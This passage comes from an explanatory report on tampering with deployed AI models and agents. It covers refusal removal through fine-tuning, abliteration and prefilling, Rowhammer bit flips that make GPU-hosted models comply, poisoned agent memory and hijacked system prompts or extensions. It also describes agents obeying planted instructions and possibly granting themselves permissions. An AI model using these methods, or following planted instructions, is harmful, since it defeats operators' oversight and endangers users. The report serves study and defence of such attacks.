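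The filtered models also gained no dangerous knowledge when fine-tuned on harmless encyclopaedia text. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

A filtered model can still use dangerous facts supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and placed a passage containing the answer before each one, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking to filtering prevented this, but no combination they tried withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the passages. This gap matters more for agents with a search tool than for a plain chatbot, because those agents routinely look up passages. O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker with such a tool could search without the model, so the model would add little.

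Filtering can work only where the harm depends on knowledge that a model doesn't need. The invoice agent needs the same skill to pay an approved invoice as to pay a $48,000 invoice without approval, so no filter could remove that skill.

### What happened when other people ran the attacks

The developers of a defence usually choose the attacks that test it. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models and searched for the settings that worked best against each model. The models had up to 8 billion parameters, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering. All nine attacks assumed that the attacker had downloaded a copy of the model. Eight retrained the weights on harmful or harmless examples, and one altered the model's internal values while it ran.

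An automated search tried 40 configurations for each pairing of model and attack, or 7,560 in all. It kept the most harmful result that stayed within the 10% limit on lost ability, measured by the MMLU-Pro test. A grading program scored answers to forbidden requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing.

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of fine-tuning that teaches the model to put helpfulness ahead of its safety rules. In a smaller trial, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under an attack that took the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83, so the larger size gave no protection.

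TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, more than any other hardened version. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the original. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may therefore be due to the model being less capable in general.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences themselves, each to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They then repeated the test with a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful. Against this attack, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of Booster and TAR in the comparison had a harmfulness score of 0.82 or higher.

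Several of these defences were designed to stop weaker attackers, such as a customer who slips a few harmful examples into a provider's fine-tuning service. Someone with a downloaded copy can use as many harmful examples as they like and try again with different settings whenever an attempt fails. An attacker looks for the lowest safety score *S* that any permitted change can produce. A test that tries only a few of those changes can miss the lowest score but can never go below it, so any error makes the defence look stronger than it is.

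Critics had made this point soon after TAR appeared. According to O'Brien and colleagues, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning attacks, and that models trained with it wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. Kuo and colleagues cite the same paper as showing that simple variations in fine-tuning defeat such defences. A 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, quoted by Hossain and colleagues, found that papers proposing a defence often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences lasted several hundred when other researchers attacked them.

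Whether a protected model resists fine-tuning can depend on a single training setting. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned protected models at five values of one setting, aiming for a score of 60% on the biosecurity questions. With the mildest value, the TAR model was still at 31% after 510 steps. With the other four, it passed 60% after roughly 66 to 126 steps on average. An unprotected model needed 10 to 30 steps at those same values, though it started from a higher score. TAR slowed the attacker by a factor of three to seven, but a few dozen extra steps take almost no compute.

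Rosati and colleagues tested the strictly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model with the same procedure. It resisted tampering at the second-highest value but passed 60% after about 126 steps at the highest. This suggests that the 10,000-step figure from O'Brien and colleagues may not hold for attacks harsher than the ones they ran. It does not straightforwardly refute their result, because they had discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

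### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM are both designed to resist attackers who fine-tune the model. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues showed that an attacker can succeed without fine-tuning. The harmful knowledge is already in the model, so the attacker only has to bypass its refusals.

They tried two well-known methods on downloaded copies. Abliteration edits the weights to remove the refusal direction that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found. Prefilling leaves the weights unchanged and starts the model's answer with a few agreeable words, which the model then continues. Neither method needs training. The table gives the share of harmful requests from one of three test sets that succeeded against versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

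| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

The abliteration column somewhat overstates the attacker's success, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as successful if any of them worked. With only the variant that had done best on separate practice requests, the success rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. Ten well-chosen variants achieved most of the effect of all 96. TAR again resisted best but was again less capable, scoring 47% on a general knowledge test where the ordinary model scored 68%.

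The proposed repair, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), follows the structure of TAR. Training repeatedly removes the refusal direction from the model at the layer where removal does the most harm, then adjusts the weights so that the edited model is less likely to produce harmful text. On a Gemma model with one billion parameters, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, but it also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from zero to 11%.

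ART alone did not protect the 8-billion-parameter Llama against fine-tuning, which succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. Combining ART with TAR lowered the success rate of fine-tuning to 43%. It also lowered that of abliteration from 99% on the unprotected model to 67%, which still leaves abliteration an effective attack. Kuo and colleagues conclude that safeguards will stay exploitable as long as they suppress compliance without removing the knowledge behind it.

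### Giving the attacker wrong answers

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, August 2026) assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusals. Its method trains a model to behave normally until someone strips out its refusals, and then to answer dangerous requests fluently but wrongly. A typical false answer keeps the tone, length and structure of a real one but gets one critical element wrong. The model seems to cooperate, and the attacker cannot easily tell which answers would fail.

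As in ART, the program simulates the removal of refusals during training. It rewards false answers in the simulated attacked state, and the original refusals and ordinary helpfulness in the normal state. The mechanism resembles a backdoor triggered by the attack. Both sets of rewards act on the same weights, so the two behaviours might not stay separate. Russinovich tested this with a harmless marker phrase in place of false answers. A model that had learned the phrase under simulated attack produced it in 0.55% of responses before a real attack and 99.98% afterwards. A model that had learned it in the ordinary way produced it in 78% of responses before the attack and 0.14% afterwards.

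He tested eight models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, and seven met the criteria he had set in advance. After an attack, 51% to 90% of those seven models' answers to new dangerous requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same kind of attack. GPT-4.1 did most of the judging. A separate grading program, which measured only how helpful the answers looked, usually gave the defended and undefended models similar scores, so an attacker who relied on appearances would probably have been satisfied.

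An attacker can do better by asking the same question many times. If the wrong values vary between answers while the right value recurs, a majority vote finds the right one. Russinovich combined 64 answers per request in this way. On Qwen3-14B, where the defence worked best, the vote produced a fully correct procedure for 2 of 24 requests, compared with 18 of 24 on the undefended model. On Qwen3.5-27B it succeeded for 15 of 24, which he calls an important failure of the defence.

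Attackers can weaken the defence further with outside information. Fine-tuning the attacked Qwen3-14B on another model's unchecked answers reduced the share of fatally flawed responses from 83% to 30%. The method suits only first releases, because an attacker who can obtain the original, undefended model can use that instead. Prompts that bypass the protected model's refusals without changing its weights also get ordinary answers.

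The defence could also harm bystanders. People download altered models for many reasons, and some would receive confident falsehoods without knowing that a defence caused them. In an audit, 6.9% of the defended outputs looked potentially more hazardous than a correct answer would have been, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. Russinovich says developers would need to disclose the defence, and that he has not established how to construct false answers that are reliably safe.

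The method also depends on the answers being slow to check. A false laboratory procedure may waste weeks of someone's work, but a thief who alters the invoice agent learns within a day whether the money has arrived.

### What a higher cost is worth

All these defences make the attacker do more work, in training steps, repeated attempts or checking. A proof that every successful attack takes at least some large amount of work would be much stronger evidence than a list of failed attacks. Rosati and colleagues prove part of what such a guarantee would need, and also why it fails.

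Their theory concerns curvature, which is how sharply the training error bends as the weights change. Where it bends sharply, training has to take small steps or it becomes unstable. Suppose the error is smooth and bowl-shaped, *L* is an upper limit on its curvature, and *d* is the distance from the released weights to the ones the attacker wants. The best method that uses only gradients is then certain to get within ε of the lowest possible error after *k* steps, where

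$$k \ge d\sqrt{\frac{2L}{\varepsilon}} - 1.$$

Making *L* a hundred times larger multiplies this number by about ten. Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, modifies a model before release so that its curvature is provably high while its outputs stay almost the same. When they fine-tuned a strongly protected 8-billion-parameter Llama, training ruined the model at every setting they tried.

The formula has an important limit. It gives a number of steps that is *enough*, so a larger *L* takes away the attacker's assurance of finishing early but does not prove that nobody can. It also assumes that the attacker trains the model in the form in which the developer released it. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it by converting the model into a larger equivalent. If the defender has raised the largest stretching factor in the weights to *M*, a model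 about *k* times the size brings it down to

$$M^{1/k}.$$

With *M* at one million, tripling the model's size reduces the factor to 100. Even an enormous increase in *M* therefore adds only a little to the attacker's work. Under mild assumptions about the network and its data, the result covers every defence that works by raising curvature in this way. It does not obviously cover data filtering, which leaves the attacker with more to teach the model.

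Some claims of resistance depend on excluding the hardest attacks. *Gradient Immunity*, for example, leaves out attackers who delete, replace or retrain the protected part of the weights, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may well be true, but the defence then relies on an accurate estimate of what those attacks require.

Sceptics can also point out that once one skilled person has removed a safeguard and published the result, everyone else can download it for free. 10a Labs' count of uncensored models shows how readily such copies spread. A defence also achieves little if an equally capable model without it is available for free.

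The case for making safeguards harder to remove is strongest when nobody is trying to remove them. A safeguard that survived a business's harmless fine-tuning would be useful even if an expert could remove it. Rosati and colleagues recommend their method for that purpose, not as security against a determined attacker. However, SpecDef also slows harmless fine-tuning, and the freedom to fine-tune is one of the main reasons to want open weights. Tamirisa and colleagues also argue that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and may be liable if anyone can easily use their model to cause serious harm.

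Delay can also be valuable against real attackers if it gives defenders enough time to put other protections in place, or if it makes people with little skill and money give up. Present evidence suggests that data filtering is the method most likely to cause such a delay, for dangers that depend on rare knowledge. For refusals in general, independent tests have found delays too short to matter much to anyone trying to remove them.

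None of this would protect the invoice company from an intruder on its host machine. Someone who can overwrite the model file doesn't need to retrain the resistant model, because they can replace it with an unprotected one.

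## Changing weights in memory while the model runs

An attacker can alter a deployed model without touching its file, because the model runs from a copy of its weights in the graphics card's memory. The serving software may not read the file again until someone restarts the agent, perhaps weeks later. If a bit changes in memory before then, a daily check of the file will still pass. A signed report of what the machine loaded at start-up would still be accurate, but it wouldn't show the change.

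An intruder with administrator rights can write new values into memory. Most of the research concerns someone with far fewer rights, such as another customer who rents time on the same card and can run only ordinary programs. Memory protection should keep that customer's programs away from everyone else's data, but an attack called Rowhammer gets around it by exploiting a physical weakness in memory chips.

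### How Rowhammer flips a bit

DRAM, the usual kind of memory chip, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in long rows. The charge leaks, so the hardware has to refresh every row many times a second. In GDDR6, the memory on many workstation graphics cards, it refreshes each row at least once every 32 milliseconds. To read any data, the chip must first activate the whole row that holds it, and each activation makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. A program that activates one row often enough between two refreshes can drain a neighbouring cell until its bit reads wrongly. The program accesses only its own memory, so memory protection doesn't block its requests.

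Newer chips pack their cells more tightly, which makes the cells easier to disturb. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) cites tests of CPU memory in which the first flips appeared after about 139,000 activations in DDR3 and about 10,000 in the next generation, DDR4. Manufacturers responded by adding circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. These circuits can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly bypassed them.

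An attacker can flip bits only in memory cells that are weak enough, so they have to find those cells and then get the victim's data stored there.

### What one flip does to a weight

Large models commonly store each weight in 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent (a power of two) and ten give the digits. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PRISONBREAK*, use this weight as an example:

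$$-1.75 \times 2^{-4} \approx -0.11.$$

The format stores an exponent by adding 15 to it, so −4 becomes 11, or 01011 in binary. If the first of those five bits flips from 0 to 1, the stored number becomes 11011, or 27, and the exponent becomes 27 − 15 = 12. The weight is now

$$-1.75 \times 2^{12} = -7{,}168,$$

which is 65,536 times as large. A flip among the ten digit bits does much less. One of them would change the weight to −1.875 × 2⁻⁴, or about −0.12. Most weights in a language model are small fractions, so a single value in the thousands can swamp the other numbers in its layer. A proof that a model stays safe under small changes to its weights would not cover a jump of this size.

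### From a broken model to a compliant one

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits with Rowhammer on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6. They found eight weak bits in four memory banks (the blocks into which a chip divides its rows), after roughly 30 hours of searching according to Hu and colleagues. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a single weight reduced accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points across five image-recognition models. In a summary of the work, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) describe a fall from 80% to 0.1% after a single flip.

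This attack requires an ordinary user account on a card shared with the victim, and the card's error correction must be off. It sabotages the model, and people would soon notice an invoice agent damaged this badly. Coalson and colleagues instead wanted a model that still worked well but no longer refused harmful requests.

The researchers first looked for the most damaging bits without considering whether they could be flipped on a real graphics card. In ten open-weight models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, between 5 and 25 flips made 80% to 98% of harmful requests succeed, with little loss of ordinary ability. A 7-billion-parameter model contains 112 billion bits at 16 bits per weight, so 25 flips change about one bit in 4.5 billion. Finding 25 suitable bits in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 took around nine days on one graphics processor. The attacker can do this work in advance on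 a downloaded copy.

On a real A6000, Coalson and colleagues could use only two weak locations in memory. They still defeated the refusals of five models, with success rates of 69% to 91%. The attack depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker's program and the victim's model take turns on the same card.
- The attacker knows the model's weights. Many services run open-weight models, and some flips also worked on related models, so a close relative may be enough.
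- The attacker can get the chosen weights placed in the weak locations.
- Error correction is off.

Coalson and colleagues expected the bit flips to suppress the model's internal refusal signal, based on other attacks of this kind. They did not see this, which suggests that the flips work through a different mechanism. A monitor that looked only for a missing refusal signal might not detect the attack. The experiments measured compliance with harmful requests in general and did not test a narrow rule such as the $10,000 approval limit. Earlier researchers have used bit flips to plant backdoors, mostly in image classifiers, and a backdoor would suit a thief better than a general loss of refusals.

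### Error-correcting memory

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA urged customers to turn on error correction, The Hacker News (2025) reported. Error correction stores check bits alongside the data. Each check bit records whether a group of data bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. The groups overlap so that each single flipped bit makes a different set of checks fail, and the hardware can locate the bit and flip it back.

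If two bits flip, the combination of failed checks normally matches no single-bit error, so the hardware reports an error it cannot correct. Three flipped bits can fail exactly the same checks as a single flip elsewhere. The hardware then flips that other bit, which was correct, records a successful correction, and returns data with four errors.

Error correction on these cards takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows some work by up to 10%, so many owners leave it off. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 or A4000 cards with error correction off by default.

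How well it protects a card depends on how rare flips are. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, inferred that NVIDIA's hardware checks data in blocks of 16 bytes, so an attacker has to get at least two flips into the same block. If *n* flips fall at random among *m* blocks, the expected number of pairs that share a block is about

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

GPUHammer produced eight flips in about 33.6 million blocks, which gives about eight chances in ten million of a pair. But the expected number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of flips. In the GPUThor experiments, an RTX A5000 had about 94,400 flips in 16.8 million blocks, for which the formula predicts about 265 pairs. The researchers counted 306 double flips and two triple flips.

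### Taking over the card and the host

The attacks published in 2026 mostly target the card's page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use, rather than the weights. A bit flip in the right entry can give an attacker's program control of its own page table. The program can then grant itself access to the rest of the card's memory, and the attacker can rewrite any weight directly, without a weak cell for each change.

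From there, some of the attacks reach the host computer. A component called the IOMMU can restrict which parts of the host's main memory a graphics card may access, but many machines run with it turned off.

Hu and colleagues tested 25 high-end NVIDIA cards from two generations, Ampere and Ada, and found that nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable. Their attack, GDDRHammer, let an ordinary user's program read and write all the host's memory. GeForge, an attack by another team, did much the same and also affected a consumer card. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000. Both attacks work only when the IOMMU is off.

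GPUBreach works even when the IOMMU is enabled. It corrupts data that the GPU is allowed to write and that is trusted by NVIDIA's driver, which runs with high privileges on the host. The attacker gains root access, meaning full administrator control.

Lin and colleagues also used GPUBreach to steal a language model's weights and to damage other models without changing their weights. To damage the models, they altered one instruction in a copy of NVIDIA's mathematics library in the card's memory. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to 0%, and checking the weights would not have detected the change.

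| Attack | Cards on which researchers showed it | Error correction | Control gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | All memory on the card and the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Off | The host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | All memory on the card, then root on the host, with the IOMMU on |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Off on all four; also on for the A6000 | Root on the host |

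GPUThor produces far more bit flips than the earlier attacks. On an A6000, it produces about 114,000 per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With error correction off, a full takeover using GPUThor took around a minute on each of the four cards. The same takeover using GPUHammer's method took nearly 22 hours on the A6000.

With error correction on, the A6000 was much harder to exploit, but the attack still worked. Lin and colleagues searched four banks, spending a day or more per bank on each data pattern, and found 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair. They also found one triple flip that the card recorded as a successful repair, which was enough to gain root access even with the IOMMU on. An attacker could also gain root access using 26 of the 94 detected errors, because the card took up to 10 milliseconds to stop the programs running on it, but this required the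 IOMMU to be off. Both routes took about four days of preparation and a final stage of less than two minutes.

It is easier for an attacker to only disrupt a service. Detected errors crashed the A6000 about once an hour, and Lin and colleagues estimate that, at typical recovery times, these crashes would make a cloud machine unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack gains root access on all four cards with error correction on. The researchers tested this only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three cards gave them no way to turn error correction on.

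### How far these are laboratory results

Researchers obtained these results on hardware they owned or rented, without attacking anyone else's service. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls this kind of attack complex and largely theoretical. That seems fair for an attempt to alter one particular company's agent, because the attacker would have to share a card with the agent, identify its model and place the right weights over weak memory cells. The description seems less fair for an attacker who can already run programs on an A6000 with error correction off and wants control of the machine. The GPUBreach code is public, and The Next Web gives 15 November 2026 as the release date for the GPUThor code.

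The vulnerable cards are also a small part of the market. Lin and colleagues found no flips with GPUThor on an RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X memory, or on an A30, which uses HBM2, a stacked type of memory for servers. They also found none on newer cards with GDDR6, including the L4 and L40, or on the A10 and a laptop RTX 3080, which belong to the same generation as the vulnerable cards. The paper lists no test of a GDDR7 card.

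These results are encouraging for companies that run large models in data centres, where cards such as the H100 use HBM, but a different access pattern might still succeed against such cards. Researchers using laboratory equipment have produced Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips after around 20,000 activations. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA's security notice suggests that several newer generations may be affected.

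### Keeping hostile programs off the card

Error correction is still worth using on the vulnerable cards. It stops every earlier attack in the table and makes a one-minute attack take several days. It also counts the errors it repairs, and a sudden rise in the count can reveal an attack in progress. However, the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so an administrator has to check it regularly. Stronger codes could repair more flips per block, but they would take up more memory and bandwidth.

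NVIDIA has updated its guidance since GPUThor. OSG (2026), an advisory for research-computing sites, summarises the new notice, which also covers how to configure the IOMMU correctly. A correctly configured IOMMU closes the simpler routes to the host, but not the routes that GPUBreach and GPUThor's triple flip used.

A company that rents a whole card doesn't share it with other tenants, but it pays for the card even when its agent is idle, which is expensive for an agent that reads a few hundred invoices a day. The company also has to keep untrusted programs off its own machine. An agent with a code shell is a particular risk because a malicious document might cause it to run an attacker's program on the card that holds its weights.

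### Checking and reloading the weights

A checksum can detect flips that error correction misses. It is a short value computed from a block of data. The company records the correct value when it loads the model, and a program recomputes it from the card's memory at regular intervals. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight fills 16 gigabytes. A card that reads 500 gigabytes a second needs at least 0.03 seconds to read them, plus the time for the calculation, so a check every ten minutes takes very little time.

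The main weakness is the time between checks. If a bit flips just after a check, the altered model runs for almost ten minutes before the next one, and if it flips at a random moment, for five minutes on average. An agent that handles an invoice every 30 seconds would process up to 20 invoices before the next check, or 10 on average, and the thief needs only one payment of $48,000. The company could hold every payment until the next check passes, which would delay suppliers by ten minutes at most.

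That precaution fails if the attacker can undo the change before the check. Someone limited to Rowhammer will usually find this hard, because a weak cell tends to flip in only one direction. Someone who controls the card's memory, as in GPUBreach, can write the original weights back. If the change lasts *d* minutes and begins at a random moment, a check every *T* minutes catches it with probability

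$$\frac{d}{T} \quad \text{for } d \le T.$$

A one-minute change therefore has a 10% chance of being detected if checks run every ten minutes. Checking every minute would catch it, but the attacker could then make a shorter change. Unpredictable check times at least prevent an attacker from timing the change to fall between two checks.

Reloading the weights from a clean file removes any flips. At 2 gigabytes a second, a 16-gigabyte model takes eight seconds to load, during which the agent is unavailable. The weak cells remain, so the company also needs to remove the hostile program or move to another card.

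Some proposed methods repair weights without a full reload. *LM-Fix* (2025) describes a system that detects flips while a language model runs and recovers the damaged weights from backup regions, which take up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory. *SANAI* (2026) builds an error-correcting code into the weights themselves, so it needs no extra memory. In tests with random errors, unprotected language models collapsed at every error rate tried, while protected ones predicted text about as well as undamaged models at error rates of up to 6%. Random errors are an easier test than flips chosen by an attacker, but *SANAI* also reports tests against chosen flips, in which the attack's success rate fell to near zero in almost all the cases tried.

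All these methods protect only the weights, so they would not detect the altered mathematics library in the GPUBreach experiment. An attacker with root access can also change the checking program, its reference value or the file from which the company reloads the model. The company would need to keep the reference value and a clean copy of the model on another machine. Even then, it could not trust a checksum computed on the compromised machine.

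## Changing an agent's objectives through its instructions, memory and settings

An attacker who cannot alter an agent's weights, on disk or on the graphics card, may still be able to change what the agent tries to do. The weights let the invoice agent read an invoice and send a payment. The $10,000 limit, the list of known suppliers and the meaning of "approved" are text and numbers outside the model, which the agent reads as it works, so changing them does not alter the model file.

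### Where an agent's objectives are written

The system prompt is the most obvious place to change an agent's objectives, but there are several others. One is a tool's description, which the model relies on to know what the tool does and when to use it. If the description of a currency converter also includes an instruction to send it every invoice for checking, the agent may do so. Another is a skill, an add-on package of written instructions, often with small programs, that people download from public marketplaces. Some agents also keep learning after release. Their developer may retrain them on users' ratings, or the agents may save finished tasks that satisfied the user as examples to follow.

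| Where | Who can usually write to it | When the agent reads it | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator's staff, and anyone who gets into their systems | Before every conversation or task | Until someone restores the text |
| Long-term memory | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads | When a task resembles a stored note; some systems load every note | Until someone deletes the note and any copies |
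| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | When it loads its list of tools | Until the supplier or operator corrects them |
| Skills | The publisher, and whoever installs them | The summary at the start of a session, the rest when a request matches it | Until someone removes the skill and anything it installed |
| Permission settings | Administrators | At start-up or before an action | Until someone restores them |
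| Feedback | Users who rate the agent's work | During retraining, or when it looks up saved examples | Until someone restores earlier weights or examples |

An agent that can write to its own permission settings could grant itself powers that nobody meant it to have.

An attacker needs access to the operator's systems to change the system prompt. They may only have to send the agent something to read to change its memory, because the agent writes its own memory. An attacker can influence the agent through feedback with only a user's account. A clerk who kept marking unapproved payments as correct could teach the invoice agent to skip approval without editing any files.

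### A single mistake or a lasting change

A forged invoice that tricks an agent into one wrong payment does not change the agent, which starts its next task with the same instructions, memory and settings. But if the agent copies something from the invoice into its memory, the attacker has tampered with the agent. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while one that stores the statement as a preference might forward every later invoice too.

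Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems on sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. The attacker controlled part of one tool's reply during the first task and did nothing afterwards. The table gives results for instructions that an automated search had adapted to each memory system.

| Memory system | Instruction took effect in the first task | Took effect in at least one later task | Share of later tasks affected |
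|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 71% | 44% |
| Memora | 25% | 67% | 30% |
| Letta | 26% | 51% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 40% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 30% | 9% |

The first two columns of results, which give shares of whole sequences, show that an agent often ignored the planted instruction at first but followed it later. A test of only its immediate reaction would therefore miss many successful attacks.

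The share of later tasks affected is the product

$$R \times F,$$

where *R* is the share of later tasks in which the memory system returned the planted instruction, and *F* is the share of those tasks in which the agent followed it. With Letta and an instruction that nobody had adapted, this was 0.649 × 0.236, or about 15%. With the adapted instruction it was 0.722 × 0.641, or about 46%. The new wording made little difference to how often the instruction came up, but it made the agent far more likely to obey.

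Planted instructions can also multiply. An agent that acts on a false note may record what it did in a new note that supports the old one, and several matching notes can make an instruction look like established practice. With A-MEM and the adapted instructions, about 63% of the later tasks in which planted material came up involved a new or rewritten note of this kind.

The attack is weaker when the agent's memory already holds many ordinary conversations. When Yang and colleagues first added about 48 of them, the planted instruction affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. With Memora, though, it still took effect at least once in 45% of the sequences, which would be enough for a thief who wants one large payment.

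### Who can plant a false memory

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an ordinary user can plant records that mislead other users. Their attack, MINJA, assumes that all users share one memory and that the attacker can only ask questions and read the answers. They tested it on a shopping agent, a medical-records agent and a question-answering agent, which ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each target, the attacker submitted 10 or 15 questions, mixed in with 30 or 50 from honest users.

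On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the intended false record. When the victim later asked about the targeted subject, the agent followed the attacker's reasoning 76.8% of the time. The rate was 57% on a medical database, where the attacker tried to make the agent look up the wrong patient, and 99% for the GPT-4o shopping agent, which the attacker steered to a different product.

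*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that these tests largely used idealised conditions. One of MINJA's experiments supports this. When the number of honest questions rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on the patient database, although it stayed above 96% on the shopping agent. Giving each user a separate memory would block the attack unless the attacker took over the victim's account. But an invoice agent would probably keep one memory for all its suppliers, since it works for a single company.

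A supplier can tamper with an agent's memory without having an account. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who control only a document that a user gives to an assistant. The attack succeeds if the assistant stores a false memory, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. When the false memory was meant to change an agent's actions, GPT-5.4 stored it in 97% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often refused openly, in only 6.5%. In later tasks on a related subject, the memory system retrieved the false memory at least 94% of the time, and the agents then acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. The full attack succeeded 3% to 66% of the time on these tasks, depending on the model, and at most 5% of the time on unrelated tasks.

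Pulipaka and colleagues also repeated some of their successful attacks on live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. These figures don't measure how often a new attack would work, but they show that the weakness exists outside the laboratory.

Warnings in the system prompt gave uneven protection. With Kimi K2.6, a carefully refined warning cut the rate of planted memories from 81% to 2.5%, but an attack designed with knowledge of that warning raised it to 37.5%. The same warning kept the rate at zero for Claude and Gemini against both attacks. *MemPoison* (2026), a test of ten agents, found that false memories did more damage when they arrived through tools or other agents than when a user typed them. The invoice agent gets most of its material through tools.

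### The change to Grok's system prompt

Attacking the system prompt usually requires an insider's access. In the best-known case, someone changed the instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X.

According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. It directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and values. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. Neowin (2025) noted that the company did not disclose who was responsible.

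xAI announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists two further measures. New checks would stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

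xAI published the prompts, but Grok's problems continued. Soon after the May incident, Grok questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust. When The Decoder (2025) reported this, xAI had not made clear whether the altered prompt was the cause. xAI later reversed further prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses. Publishing a prompt helps outsiders find a bad instruction but doesn't stop the company from using one.

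### An altered release of Amazon's coding assistant

A compromised supplier can change the agents of many customers at once. In July 2025, Amazon Web Services disclosed that an attacker had put malicious code into version 1.84.0 of its Amazon Q Developer extension, a coding assistant for the popular editor Visual Studio Code.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the change to an access token, a kind of password that Amazon's automated build service used to reach the extension's public code. The token had broader rights than it should have. According to a companion AWS notice (2025), the build service could run code proposed by outsiders, and the attacker exploited this to steal the token. The attacker then added code directly to the project, and the next release automatically included it.

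Anyone who installed or updated the extension while version 1.84.0 was available could have received the code. AWS's notice gives no number of installations, but *CodeBreach*, an investigation by the cloud-security company Wiz, confirms that users downloaded the release and that the code ran on their machines. Amazon's controls had let through the code, which was meant to call the Q agent. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public list of vulnerabilities, the code started whenever the extension did, but a syntax error by the attacker stopped the call from working. AWS concluded that the code had changed nothing in customers' systems.

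AWS replaced the token, withdrew the release and told customers to move to version 1.85.0. Wiz later found a related weakness in the build settings of other AWS projects. In January 2026 AWS reported that it had audited all its public projects and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the weakness.

Attackers can also use configuration files. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw that let the software behind its coding assistants automatically run commands from a project's configuration files. The victim had to open a hostile project and confirm that they trusted it. Programmers often open projects written by strangers, so the confirmation may not protect them much.

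### Malicious skills

The attacker behind the Amazon Q release had to break into a supplier, whereas someone who publishes a malicious skill only has to persuade people to install it. The skill then usually runs with all the rights of the person who installed it.

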